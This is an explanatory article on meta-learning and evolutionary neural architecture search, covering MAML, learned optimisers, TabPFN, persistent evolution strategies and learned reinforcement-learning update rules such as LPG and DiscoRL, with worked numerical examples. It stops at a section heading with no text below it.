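# Meta-learning and evolutionary neural architecture search: how systems that design other models work and where they fail

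## What meta-learning and evolutionary architecture search each do

Meta-learning and evolutionary neural architecture search both automate part of the design of a machine learning system. Meta-learning trains across many tasks to improve how a model learns a new one. It produces part of the learning procedure, such as good initial weights or a rule for updating them. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a network's structure, and ordinary training then sets the weights. Evolutionary NAS makes small changes to existing structures, trains and scores the results, and keeps the better ones as parents for the next round.

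### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the sum. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are, what operation each performs and which layers feed into which. Weights are continuous, so a small change to one of them changes the output slightly, but most architectural choices are discrete. For example, a connection between two layers either exists or does not. This difference explains much of why the two fields search in different ways.

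Training sets a network's weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on examples with known answers. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w that multiplies the input, and its one training example has input 2 and correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient of that loss is −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. With a learning rate (the factor that converts a gradient into a step) of 0.05, w moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3.

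A low loss on the training examples may only mean that the network has memorised them. The usual remedy is to hold some data out of training. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that uses 80% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The validation loss shows during training whether the network can tell the animals apart in images outside the training set. The test set is used only once, for the final figure. Keeping the validation and test sets separate matters even more when a search compares thousands of candidates by validation loss. The search will favour some candidates that were merely lucky on the validation images, so the winner's validation loss will be too low as an estimate of its loss on new images.

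### The two nested loops

Both methods put one loop inside another. The inner loop trains one model on one task in the ordinary way, and the outer loop changes something that the inner loop holds fixed. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) compares the two levels to a leader and a follower, because the inner training depends on what the outer loop has chosen and cannot alter it.

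In meta-learning the outer loop works over a task distribution, the collection of tasks from which training draws. Hoppmann and Scholz extend their example to many kinds of animal with only ten images of each, eight of them for training. Eight images are too few to train an ordinary classifier from nothing. But telling cats from dogs and telling cats from horses call for much the same skills, such as finding the animal in the picture and recognising ears and noses, and a meta-learner can acquire those skills from many small tasks of this sort. Write ω for the meta-parameters, the numbers that the outer loop adjusts, and θ for the model's weights. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is

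$$\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\left[L^{\text{val}}_{T}\big(\theta^{*}_{T}(\omega)\big)\right]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}_{T}(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L^{\text{train}}_{T}(\theta;\omega).$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop, which finds the weights with the lowest training loss for a task T, learning in the way that ω prescribes. The left-hand part measures the validation loss of those weights, averages it over tasks drawn from the distribution p(T), and looks for the ω with the lowest average. The inner minimum is an idealisation, because a working system only has the weights that a few steps of training reach. Hoppmann and Scholz use separate symbols for these weights and the optimal ones. Much of the benefit of meta-learning comes from the difference between the two, because if training always reached the same best weights, neither the starting point nor the learning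 rate would affect the result.

The one-weight model is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose each task has its own target value for w and one training example with the input 2, and the model takes a single gradient step from w = 1. It is then scored on a validation example with the input 1. The only meta-parameter is the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, two tasks with targets 3 and 5 end with validation losses of 1.44 and 5.76, an average of 3.6. At 0.125, both losses are zero, because one step at that rate removes the error exactly for any target. The outer loop has therefore found a learning rule that solves every task in this family. Now suppose a new task has the training input 3 and the target 3. The same rule moves w from 1 to 5.5, well past the target. The training loss rises from 36 to 56.25, and every further step increases it. The original tasks could not have revealed this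 problem because they all used the input 2.

Architecture search has a similar formula. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write it as

$$\min_{a\in A}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(w^{*}(a),a\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(a)=\arg\min_{w}\, L_{\text{train}}(w,a).$$

Here a is an architecture, w is its weights, and A is the search space, the set of architectures the search can propose. The dataset, training procedure, and time or computation budget stay fixed. Common search spaces range from a few thousand architectures to more than 10²⁰, so training every architecture is impossible in most of them. Architectures are also usually discrete, so there is no gradient to follow from one to the next, although some methods blend the options during the search and pick one at the end. An evolutionary search doesn't need a gradient, only a fitness, which is the score it uses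 to rank candidates.

David Ha's Backprop NEAT experiment of 2016 has both loops on a very small scale. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, Ha and Risto Miikkulainen, gives the details. The task is to sort points on a plane into two classes from their coordinates. The first networks can only divide the plane with a straight line. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which changes a network's units and connections, proposes new structures, and gradient descent trains the weights of each. The fitness is

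$$f=-E\sqrt{1+rc},$$

where E is the error after training, c the number of connections, and r a factor that sets how heavily size counts. If r is 0.1, say, a network with 30 connections scores −2E and one with 3 connections about −1.14E, so the larger network has to cut the error by about 43% to draw level. E is the error on the training set. The penalty on size therefore takes over part of the work that validation loss does in White and colleagues' formula, since simpler networks tend to generalise better. For points in concentric circles, the evolved networks often contained sine, square and Gaussian functions, which suit a round pattern, though the inputs were only the raw coordinates and a constant.

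According to the same chapter, this kind of fitness score measures an architecture together with its training settings. A good architecture that trains badly at the chosen learning rate gets a poor score, and the search discards it. Evolution would also produce different networks if the number of training steps changed.

### Where they differ and where they overlap

The meta-learning formula averages over tasks, which architecture search normally does not do, and the outer loops of the two methods adjust different kinds of objects. Most of the practical differences between the methods follow from these two.

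| | Meta-learning | Evolutionary architecture search |
|---|---|---|
| What is searched | Meta-parameters: starting weights, learning rates, or the weights of a learned optimiser (a small network that turns gradients into weight updates) | Structures: operations, connections, sizes |
| What signal guides the search | Validation loss after learning, averaged over many tasks, often with its gradient | The fitness of each trained candidate, usually on one task, without a gradient |
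| What is reused afterwards | The way of learning, on new tasks | The architecture, with newly trained weights |
| When the cost is paid | Before the new tasks arrive; later tasks share it | Before the final network trains; wider use of the design spreads it |
| How it typically fails | The learned rule suits the training tasks and not the new ones | Cheap scores misrank candidates, or the search adds little to a search space that people had already filled with good parts |

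Training a meta-learner can be worth the computation if the gains add up over all the later tasks that use the learned rule. Hospedales and colleagues observe that a method that works on a single task has no later tasks to benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a better result on that task or learns quickly enough to help during it. The same applies to searching for an architecture on one dataset, unless people go on to use the architecture elsewhere.

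Meta-learning and architecture search also fail in different ways. Meta-learning can overfit to its training tasks, which Hospedales and colleagues call meta-overfitting and consider relatively common, especially when those tasks are few. The learning rate of 0.125 is an extreme case. For architecture search, *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* reports that plain random search can come within half a percent of more sophisticated methods, and attributes this to the hand-designed building blocks already supplying much of the performance.

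How far the two fields overlap depends on the definition of meta-learning, which researchers disagree about. With only one task, the average in the first formula disappears, and if ω is an architecture, the first formula becomes the second. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) uses this connection to treat meta-learning and hyperparameter tuning as one nested problem (hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not change). Hospedales and colleagues count architecture search, including evolutionary search, as meta-learning. They exclude random search and Bayesian optimisation of hyperparameters because they reserve the term for methods that optimise an explicit outer objective end to end.

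Evolution can also be the outer loop of a meta-learner in the stricter sense, one that trains on many tasks to produce a learning rule. Its main advantage is that it needs no derivative of the inner loop, which may run for thousands of steps or contain operations that have no derivative. The candidates can also train in parallel, and a varied population is less likely to get stuck at a mediocre solution. However, Hospedales and colleagues note that the necessary population grows rapidly with the number of meta-parameters, and that evolution generally fits large models less well than gradient methods do.

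The 2025 textbook uses the word "metalearning" most broadly. Its chapter *Optimization of Neural Network Designs* applies it to the evolution of architectures, activation functions, loss functions, data augmentation, learning mechanisms and even the evolutionary algorithm itself. One example is the Baikal loss, an evolved loss function that discourages overfitting by penalising outputs that come extremely close to the correct value. In another example, one evolutionary process produces a network that keeps a simulated helicopter hovering in wind, and a second process tunes eight settings of the first, such as the population size and the probability of mutation. The automatically tuned version found better controllers in less time than one whose eight settings researchers had adjusted by hand.

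Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, would not count the helicopter as metalearning. He requires a learning algorithm that is written in a general programming language and can modify its own code, and he explicitly excludes methods that only adjust mutation rates. He does agree with Hospedales and colleagues that meta-learning differs from simple transfer learning, in which a network trains on one task and then adapts its weights to another. The first round of training in transfer learning has no outer objective, so nothing in it measures how well the weights will help the network learn the next task.

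The narrow usage is more practical for people who build or judge systems, because using one word for both makes it easy to offer the wrong evidence. A claim about a learned rule needs evidence from new tasks, whereas a claim about an architecture needs full training runs, and new data if the design is meant for wider use.

### A short history

Meta-learning was linked with evolution from early on. In his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. By his later account, one part of the thesis applied genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs) to itself, so that evolution would breed better ways of evolving programs, with further levels above that. Hospedales and colleagues instead describe the thesis as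 a proposal for neural networks that read their own weights and predict updates to them, but Schmidhuber dates his networks of that type to 1992. In the thesis abstract, he concedes that his experiments show no concrete case of self-reference and that the machines of the day fell clearly short of what the idea needed. Hospedales and colleagues trace the first proposals for training meta-learners by gradient descent, an alternative to evolution, to 1991. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter used gradient descent to train recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, to learn quadratic functions of two variables quickly.

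Architecture search dates from at least the late 1980s, according to White and colleagues. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolved connections and weights together. Ha's 2016 experiment left the weights to gradient descent, a combination that others had tried many times before deep learning. He published it as a personal blog post, and Jeff Dean of Google wrote to him about separating the search for an architecture from the search for weights. Ha soon joined Google Brain, the company's research group, where Barret Zoph led a project on architecture search with Quoc Le. Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward, rather than evolution. A recurrent network called the controller generated each architecture piece by piece, and its reward depended on the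 architecture's validation accuracy after training. The search trained 12,800 architectures, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. After further tuning of the training settings, the best one reached a test error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. That was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar design, but the paper also lists a hand-designed network of 190 layers, DenseNet-BC, at 3.46%. White and colleagues nevertheless credit the paper with bringing architecture search to wide attention, and they report that more than 1,000 papers on the subject appeared in the two years before their survey.

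## Training a starting point or an optimiser across many tasks

The first decision in building a meta-learner is which part of the learning procedure the outer loop should train. The usual choices are the initial weights, the rule that updates them, and a network that takes in a whole dataset and returns predictions without updating any weights.

### A learned starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML for problems in which each new task comes with only a few examples. The meta-parameters ω are the starting weights themselves, and ordinary gradient descent does the rest. One round of meta-training has four steps:

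1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. For each task T, take a gradient step from the shared starting weights on a few training examples. The adapted weights are $\theta_T=\omega-\alpha\nabla L^{\text{train}}_T(\omega)$.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on other examples from the same task.
4. Change the starting weights to lower the sum of those losses: $\omega\leftarrow\omega-\beta\,\nabla_\omega\sum_T L^{\text{val}}_T(\theta_T)$.

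Here α and β are the learning rates of the inner and outer loops. Step 4 needs the gradient with respect to the starting weights, although the loss depends on the adapted ones. With a single inner step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\omega L^{\text{val}}_T(\theta_T)=\left(I-\alpha H_T\right)\nabla L^{\text{val}}_T(\theta_T),$$

where I is the identity matrix and H_T is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at ω. The matrix enters because moving the starting weights also changes the gradient that the inner step will follow. Computing its effect takes an extra backward pass through the network. First-order MAML skips that pass and uses the plain gradient at the adapted weights.

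Omitting the second-derivative term, as first-order MAML does, can give a worse starting point even for a model with one weight. Suppose one task has the loss ½θ² and another has the steeper loss 1.5(θ − 4)², and the inner loop takes one step at a rate of 0.25. Ordinary pre-training, which minimises the summed loss before adaptation, would start at θ = 3, first-order MAML at 2 and full MAML at 1. After the inner step, the summed losses are 2.63, 1.5 and 1.13 respectively. The step covers three quarters of the distance to the minimum on the steep task but only one quarter on the shallow one, so the best starting point is closer to the shallow task's minimum. MAML needs the second-derivative term to fully account for this difference.

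In practice the shortcut may reduce accuracy very little. Finn and colleagues tested both versions on MiniImagenet, a set of small photographs. Each task was to tell apart five classes absent from meta-training. With one labelled image per class, full MAML reached 48.70% accuracy and the first-order version 48.07%, a difference well within the error margins of about 1.8 points. With five images per class, the figures were 63.11% and 63.15%. Skipping the extra pass sped up the network computation by roughly 33%. Finn and colleagues suggest that the accuracies are similar partly because networks of this kind are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are close to zero. In the one-weight example, the curvature is large relative to the inner learning rate, so the shortcut does noticeably worse.

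Another experiment shows how a MAML start differs from a pre-trained one. Each task was to fit a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase from a handful of points. A network pre-trained on all the waves adapted badly, because different waves give contradictory outputs for the same input. The MAML network adapted from five points, and it recovered the wave across the whole range even when all the points lay in one half. It also kept improving over further gradient steps, although meta-training had optimised only its performance after the first.

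MAML suits families of tasks that each have few examples and can share one architecture. It learns starting weights for one particular network, so a network with different layers cannot use them.

### A learned optimiser

A learned optimiser avoids that restriction because it handles each weight of the model separately. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe a standard design, a network of three layers whose own weights are the meta-parameters. For every weight in the model, it receives a short list of features, such as the current gradient, a running average of past gradients (momentum) and a running measure of their typical size. Its two outputs are a direction d and a magnitude m, and the update is

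$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n-\lambda_1\,d\,e^{\lambda_2 m}.$$

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are usually both 0.001. If the network outputs d = 2 and m = 100 for a weight, that weight falls by about 0.0022. The same small network runs for every weight at every step, so it can train a model of any size. Adam, the most widely used hand-written rule, uses a fixed formula to combine much the same running averages.

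Some designs learn less than this. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) rescales the small network's output to a standard size and leaves the learning rate for the user to tune, so the outer loop only has to learn how the update should vary from weight to weight.

A learned optimiser suits long training runs on models that differ in size or structure, but it is the hardest of the three to meta-train because its effect on the model builds up over thousands of steps.

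### Learning inside one forward pass

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, built for data in tables. It adapts to a new dataset without an inner loop of weight updates. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) give it the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new dataset, and it predicts the missing labels in one forward pass. What it learns about the dataset exists only in the values that pass through its layers, as when a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

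The outer loop is ordinary gradient training on about 100 million synthetic tables. To make each table, a generator draws a random graph of causes and effects and feeds random noise into the graph's starting nodes. It passes the values along the connections through small neural networks, decision trees or functions that turn numbers into categories, adding more noise on the way. Some nodes become the table's columns, and another becomes the target to predict. The generator also adds defects such as missing values so that the transformer learns to cope with them. Finally, it hides the targets of some rows, and the transformer trains to predict them from the rest of the table.

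In Bayesian terms, the generator defines a prior, a set of assumptions about which kinds of table are likely. The trained network approximates the prediction that Bayes' rule would give under that prior,

$$p\left(y_{\text{test}}\mid X_{\text{test}},X_{\text{train}},y_{\text{train}}\right).$$

The quality of its predictions on real data therefore depends on how closely the synthetic tables resemble real ones.

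Pre-training TabPFN took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards. On 29 real classification datasets, TabPFN with default settings averaged 0.939 on a scale where the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. CatBoost, which is based on decision trees and was the strongest competing method with default settings, averaged 0.752. After up to four hours of tuning per dataset, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost 0.822. These comparisons cover tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 input columns.

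The limits have since grown. Prior Labs, which develops the model, states in its technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that the September 2026 version accepts a million rows and 6,000 features and has 220 million weights. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes such limits as soft and lists lower figures than Prior Labs does for some earlier versions. Computing time is also a limit, since it grows with the square of the number of training rows above 128,000.

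Accuracy also depends on the kind of table. In the company's own tests, carefully tuned conventional neural networks did best on very large tables and on tables whose test rows came from a later period or from groups absent in training. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on both the later-period and the new-group tests. An outside paper, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), reports that the tree-based method XGBoost beat the previous version, TabPFN-3, on two large collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on three smaller medical datasets, by margins within the reported spread.

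TabPFN suits someone who has a small or medium-sized table and wants a good prediction immediately. It doesn't help with training an image classifier or a language model, because its learning procedure works only on tables. The licence for the published version 3.5 weights excludes commercial use.

### A worked example with one learning rate

The simplest possible learned optimiser has a single meta-parameter, the learning rate η. In the previous section's example, one rate suited every training task exactly, but here the outer loop has to compromise. Suppose each task has the loss ½aθ², where a sets how steep the curve is. The weight θ starts at 1, and the inner loop takes one gradient step. The gradient is aθ, so the step moves θ to 1 − ηa and the loss becomes ½a(1 − ηa)². With two training tasks, a = 1 and a = 2, the outer loop minimises the average

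$$J(\eta)=\tfrac12\left[\tfrac12(1-\eta)^2+(1-2\eta)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − η) + 4(1 − 2η) = 0, so the best shared rate is η = 5/9, or about 0.556. The ideal rate would be 1 for the first task alone and 0.5 for the second. The shared rate still works well, reducing the first loss from 0.5 to 0.099, the second from 1 to 0.012, and the average from 0.75 to 0.056.

On a task with a = 4, the same rate multiplies θ by 1 − 20/9 = −11/9 at each step, so the weight jumps across the minimum and lands further from it. The loss grows by a factor of (11/9)², about 1.49, per step, from 2 to about 111 after ten steps. Training diverges in this way on any task with a above 3.6.

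### Why the outer gradient is hard to compute

With one inner step, the derivative of the outer objective takes one line of algebra. A learned optimiser may control thousands of steps, and the derivative must then pass back through all of them. In the example, the weight after N steps is (1 − ηa)^N, and its derivative with respect to η is −Na(1 − ηa)^(N−1). For N = 50 and η = 5/9, the size of this derivative is about 3.7 million when a = 4 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ when a = 1. An update using the first value would move the meta-parameter much too far, and the second value is too small to change it.

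Real networks add further problems. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) point out in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* that long unrolls can make the outer loss chaotic and nearly discontinuous in places, where a tiny change in the meta-parameters alters the whole course of training. Passing gradients back through the unroll also requires storing the intermediate values of every step in memory. The outer loop makes only one update per complete training run.

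The usual remedy is to cut the run into short unrolls, update the meta-parameters after each one, and ignore how earlier unrolls shaped the current one's starting weights. This biases the gradient, sometimes enough to reverse its sign. An example uses the tasks a = 1 and a = 2 again, with five-step inner runs, an outer objective that sums the losses at every step, and a current rate of 0.57. The full gradient is −0.064, so the rate should go up. If each step is treated as a separate unroll, the gradients add up to +0.044 and the rate goes down. A higher rate overshoots slightly on the steeper task, and the harm appears in the first step. Its benefit on the other task carries forward from step to step, so cutting the run leaves most of that benefit out of the gradient.

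The same thing happens with real networks. In an experiment from *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), the outer loop tuned Adam's learning rate for a small image classifier. The rate started close to its best value, but severely shortened unrolls pushed it down and made the outer loss worse. The combined gradient from the short unrolls was anti-correlated with the true gradient.

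Somewhat longer unrolls do not reliably reduce the bias. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) warns that training dynamics are too complex to assume that the bias shrinks steadily as the unroll lengthens.

### Evolution strategies and Persistent Evolution Strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the backward pass. They add random noise to the meta-parameters, run the inner loop with each noisy version, and compare the losses. If ε⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th perturbation, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the estimate from N trials is

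$$\hat g^{\text{ES}}=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon^{(i)}\,L\big(\omega+\varepsilon^{(i)}\big).$$

A perturbation that gives a high loss shifts the estimate in its own direction, and the outer loop then moves the opposite way. In practice each perturbation is paired with its negative, which removes much of the noise. In the worked example, suppose η is 0.3, σ is 0.1, and the first pair of perturbations is +0.1 and −0.1. The average loss is 0.11 at η = 0.4 and 0.34 at η = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.1 × (0.11 − 0.34) / (2 × 0.01) = −1.15. This is the exact slope because J is quadratic. An outer step of size 0.1 raises η to 0.415, closer to 5/9.

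The outer objective can even be accuracy, which has no useful gradient. On average, the method follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective, which evens out the near-jumps. But each estimate requires N complete training runs. Splitting those runs into short unrolls brings the bias back, because all the trials in a new unroll start from the same model state, so comparing them doesn't measure how different meta-parameters would have affected earlier training.

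Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), which Vicol and colleagues introduced, keeps the short unrolls and removes this bias. It works as follows:

1. Give each of N trials its own copy of the model and a running total ξ⁽ⁱ⁾, which starts at zero.
2. Draw a new perturbation ε⁽ⁱ⁾ for each trial, in pairs of opposite sign.
3. Continue each trial for K inner steps from its own current state, using the meta-parameters ω + ε⁽ⁱ⁾, and record the loss L⁽ⁱ⁾ over those steps.
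4. Add ε⁽ⁱ⁾ to the running total ξ⁽ⁱ⁾.
5. Estimate the gradient with the formula below and update ω.
6. Return to step 2 without resetting the models or the totals. Reset both only when the inner training run is over.

$$\hat g^{\text{PES}}=\frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi^{(i)}\,L^{(i)}$$

PES changes the formula only by replacing the latest perturbation with the running total. A two-step run on the task a = 1 shows why this helps. If the learning rates in the two steps are η₁ and η₂, the loss after the second step is ½(1 − η₁)²(1 − η₂)². When both rates are 0.5, the slope with respect to each is −0.125. Both are the same meta-parameter, so the true slope is the sum, −0.25. Evolution strategies with one-step unrolls vary only η₂ in the second step, so they estimate the slope as −0.125. PES has varied both rates, and multiplying the loss by the sum of the two perturbations recovers the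 full −0.25 on average, apart from a small effect of the blurring. The gap widens as training goes on, and at the tenth step, one-step unrolls without the running total would recover only a tenth of the true slope.

Vicol and colleagues first tested persistent evolution strategies (PES) on an artificial problem in which short unrolls give a gradient of the wrong sign. Passing gradients back through 1 or 10 steps failed to converge, and it needed 100 steps to move in the right direction. PES with 1,000 trials did almost as well as an exact method. They then meta-trained a learned optimiser for a small network on CIFAR-10, with inner runs of 1,000 steps and unrolls of only four. PES reached lower losses than evolution strategies on the same short unrolls, and its results varied less with the optimiser's initial weights. When they tuned a learning-rate schedule for 5,000 steps of training on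 handwritten digits, evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while PES found the right one for both training loss and validation accuracy.

For each trial, PES has to store a separate copy of the model and a running total with one entry per meta-parameter. The running totals also accumulate noise. On a small language task, Vicol and colleagues found that splitting a sequence into more unrolls first reduced the variance of the estimate and then increased it in proportion to the number of unrolls. If the loss is differentiable, adding the exact gradient of the latest unroll can cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. PES also has a smaller error, which arises because the outer loop changes ω during a training run, so the model's current state partly reflects older values of ω. Small outer steps limit this error but slow down meta-training.

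### Choosing the tasks, the unroll length and the outer objective

The task set determines what the learned rule can handle. In the worked example, adding the task a = 4 to the training set lowers the best shared rate from 0.556 to 21/73, about 0.288, and removes the divergence. However, it also slows learning on the original tasks, and one step now leaves 51% of the loss on the task a = 1, compared with 20% before. A single shared rate cannot adapt to each task. A learned optimiser that receives gradient features can in principle detect a steep loss and take smaller steps, but it will learn to do so only if meta-training includes steep tasks.

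Researchers have obtained enough tasks in different ways. Finn and colleagues drew five classes at a time from the 64 training classes of MiniImagenet, which allows more than seven million combinations, though all reuse the same photographs. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, can change the generator when it finds a weakness. For version 3.5, it adjusted the generator to produce more tables with many features, with categories that take many values, and with test rows from a different group than the training rows. Results on such tables improved, but the company also redesigned the network, so it is unclear how much the new tables contributed. Moudgil and colleagues limited computation by using four image-classification tasks on pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels.

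The unroll length involves two numbers, the length of the whole inner run and the number of steps between outer updates. PES allows the number of steps between updates to be small, and Moudgil and colleagues use 50. The length of the inner run still has to resemble that of the training runs where the rule will later be used. In the worked example, the best learning rate rises from 0.556 to 0.659 when the goal is the lowest loss after ten steps instead of one. After ten steps, the loss at 0.556 is more than 100 times higher than at 0.659, although both losses are tiny. Longer runs do not make up for missing tasks, though. On the task a = 4, the loss grows by a factor of 2.67 per step at 0.659, compared with 1.49 at 0.556.

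Long runs take a lot of computation, and early in meta-training they often diverge because the rule is still poor. *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* (2019) raised the unroll length from 100 to 10,000 steps over 5,000 outer updates, varied it at random by 20%, and stopped any run whose loss rose above twice its initial value. Some random seeds still failed to converge. Moudgil and colleagues instead draw each run's length at random between 100 and 2,000 steps, on a logarithmic scale, so about half the runs are shorter than 450 steps. Huang and colleagues object that starting every run from random weights uses most of the computation on the early phase of training, which the optimiser already handles well. Their method, ELO, starts some runs from saved states further along.

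The outer objective can be the average loss over the run or the loss at the end. For two-step runs in the worked example, the best rate is 0.571 for the average and 0.620 for the final loss. The average rewards fast early progress and provides feedback after every unroll. The final loss is closer to what most users want, but a rule that optimises it may let the loss stay high for much of the run. PES can also target the final loss, which equals the starting loss plus the sum of the step-to-step changes, so each change can serve as the loss for its step. Moudgil and colleagues chose the average for Celo2, while the earlier optimiser VeLO was meta-trained on the final loss.

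The score from a single run can be misleading under either objective. When the inner loop is itself an evolutionary search, *Optimization of Neural Network Designs* recommends combining several measures over repeated runs, including the best and average results, their spread and the shape of the learning curve. A model that needs little compute can then predict the outer score from these measures and replace most of the inner runs. On the helicopter task, using a random forest (an average over many decision trees) as the predictor improved the outer search considerably, but a simple quadratic fit was so unreliable that the search did worse than with no predictor.

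## Discovering a reinforcement learning algorithm

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, such as a video game, and receives rewards, such as points. The agent tries to maximize its total reward by using trial and error to improve its policy, which is the probability it gives each action in each situation.

The learned optimisers described in the previous section start from a loss that a person has written, but reinforcement learning has no ready-made loss because nobody tells the agent which action was correct. The update rule must use the rewards to determine how the policy should change. Most hand-written rules rely on a value function, which is the agent's prediction of its future reward. Suppose an action earns nothing now and the agent values the next situation at 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes later rewards count for less,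 the target for the current situation is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the agent had predicted 0.5, the rule raises that prediction and makes the action more likely. This method of correcting one prediction with another is called bootstrapping, and it lets an agent learn from a short stretch of play, long before the final score arrives.

A neural network can replace this arithmetic. It takes a record of what the agent did and received, and outputs how the policy and predictions should change. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights so that agents trained with this rule earn more reward.

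### Learned Policy Gradient

Earlier attempts had kept the value function and learned only how to change the policy. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out to learn the predictions too. Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network that runs backwards over 20 steps of play. At each step it takes the reward, the discount factor, a flag for the end of the episode, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next states. It never takes the observation or the action itself, so the same rule fits any environment. It outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ for a vector of 30 numbers that the agent has to predict. The agent's weights then move in the direction

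$$\Delta\theta\propto\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\alpha_y\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\right].$$

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second moves the prediction y towards its target, where D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are and α_y sets the weight of this term. The formula doesn't give the 30 numbers in y a meaning. They affect the policy only if the outer loop finds targets for them that later help the network compute π̂.

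Meta-training ran 960 agents in parallel on 15 toy environments, which were small grid worlds and chains of states where the first action determines the reward at the end. After every five agent updates, the system passed a gradient back through those updates to the rule. This took about 24 hours on 16 cores of Google's TPU chips. Oh and colleagues then found that a small network could recover the true value function from the 30 numbers, at several discount factors. A variant of LPG with a hand-written value function did much worse, so most of the benefit came from learning what to predict.

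LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of the toy environments. On the 57 far more complex games of the Atari benchmark, its agents beat human players on 14 but scored below A2C overall. Atari was not a fully independent test, because the team chose the final rule and its settings by their results on two of the 57 games. The number of games on which the agents beat humans rose quickly as the team added toy environments to meta-training, which suggested that a larger and harder set of environments might produce a competitive rule.

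### How DiscoRL works

Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind followed this up five years later. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe the result, DiscoRL, in the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and on its project page, *disco rl*. The discovery process has five steps:

1. Create a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Every agent outputs a policy π and two prediction vectors with no preset meaning, y for the current situation and z for each possible action. It also outputs an ordinary estimate of each action's value and a prediction about its own policy.
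2. Let each agent play for a short stretch, and give the record to a shared network, the meta-network.
3. The meta-network outputs targets for the policy and for both prediction vectors.
4. Each agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
5. After several such updates, measure how much reward the agents earn and adjust the meta-network in the direction that would have made them earn more. Then return to step 2.

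In a simplified form based on *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of reading notes on the *Nature* paper, the agent's loss in step 4 is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{aux}}+\sum_{v\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D\big(\hat v,\,v_\theta\big)\Big],$$

where v̂ is the meta-network's target for each of the three outputs v, D is a distance of the same kind as in LPG, and L_aux covers the two conventional outputs. The adjustment in step 5 follows the meta-gradient

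$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta}\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\eta}\right].$$

Here η stands for the meta-network's weights and J for the agents' reward. The first factor measures how the reward depends on the agents' weights, and the second measures how those weights would have differed under a slightly different rule. Computing the second factor requires passing gradients back through a window of agent updates, which uses a lot of memory and introduces truncation bias, as it does with learned optimisers.

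DiscoRL's rule can express more than LPG's. To update the policy, LPG outputs a single number that raises or lowers the probability of the action taken, while DiscoRL's meta-network outputs target probabilities for all actions. DiscoRL also adds a separate prediction for each action. People still designed the agent's architecture, the value output, the form of the loss and the outer loop.

### What the discovered rules achieved

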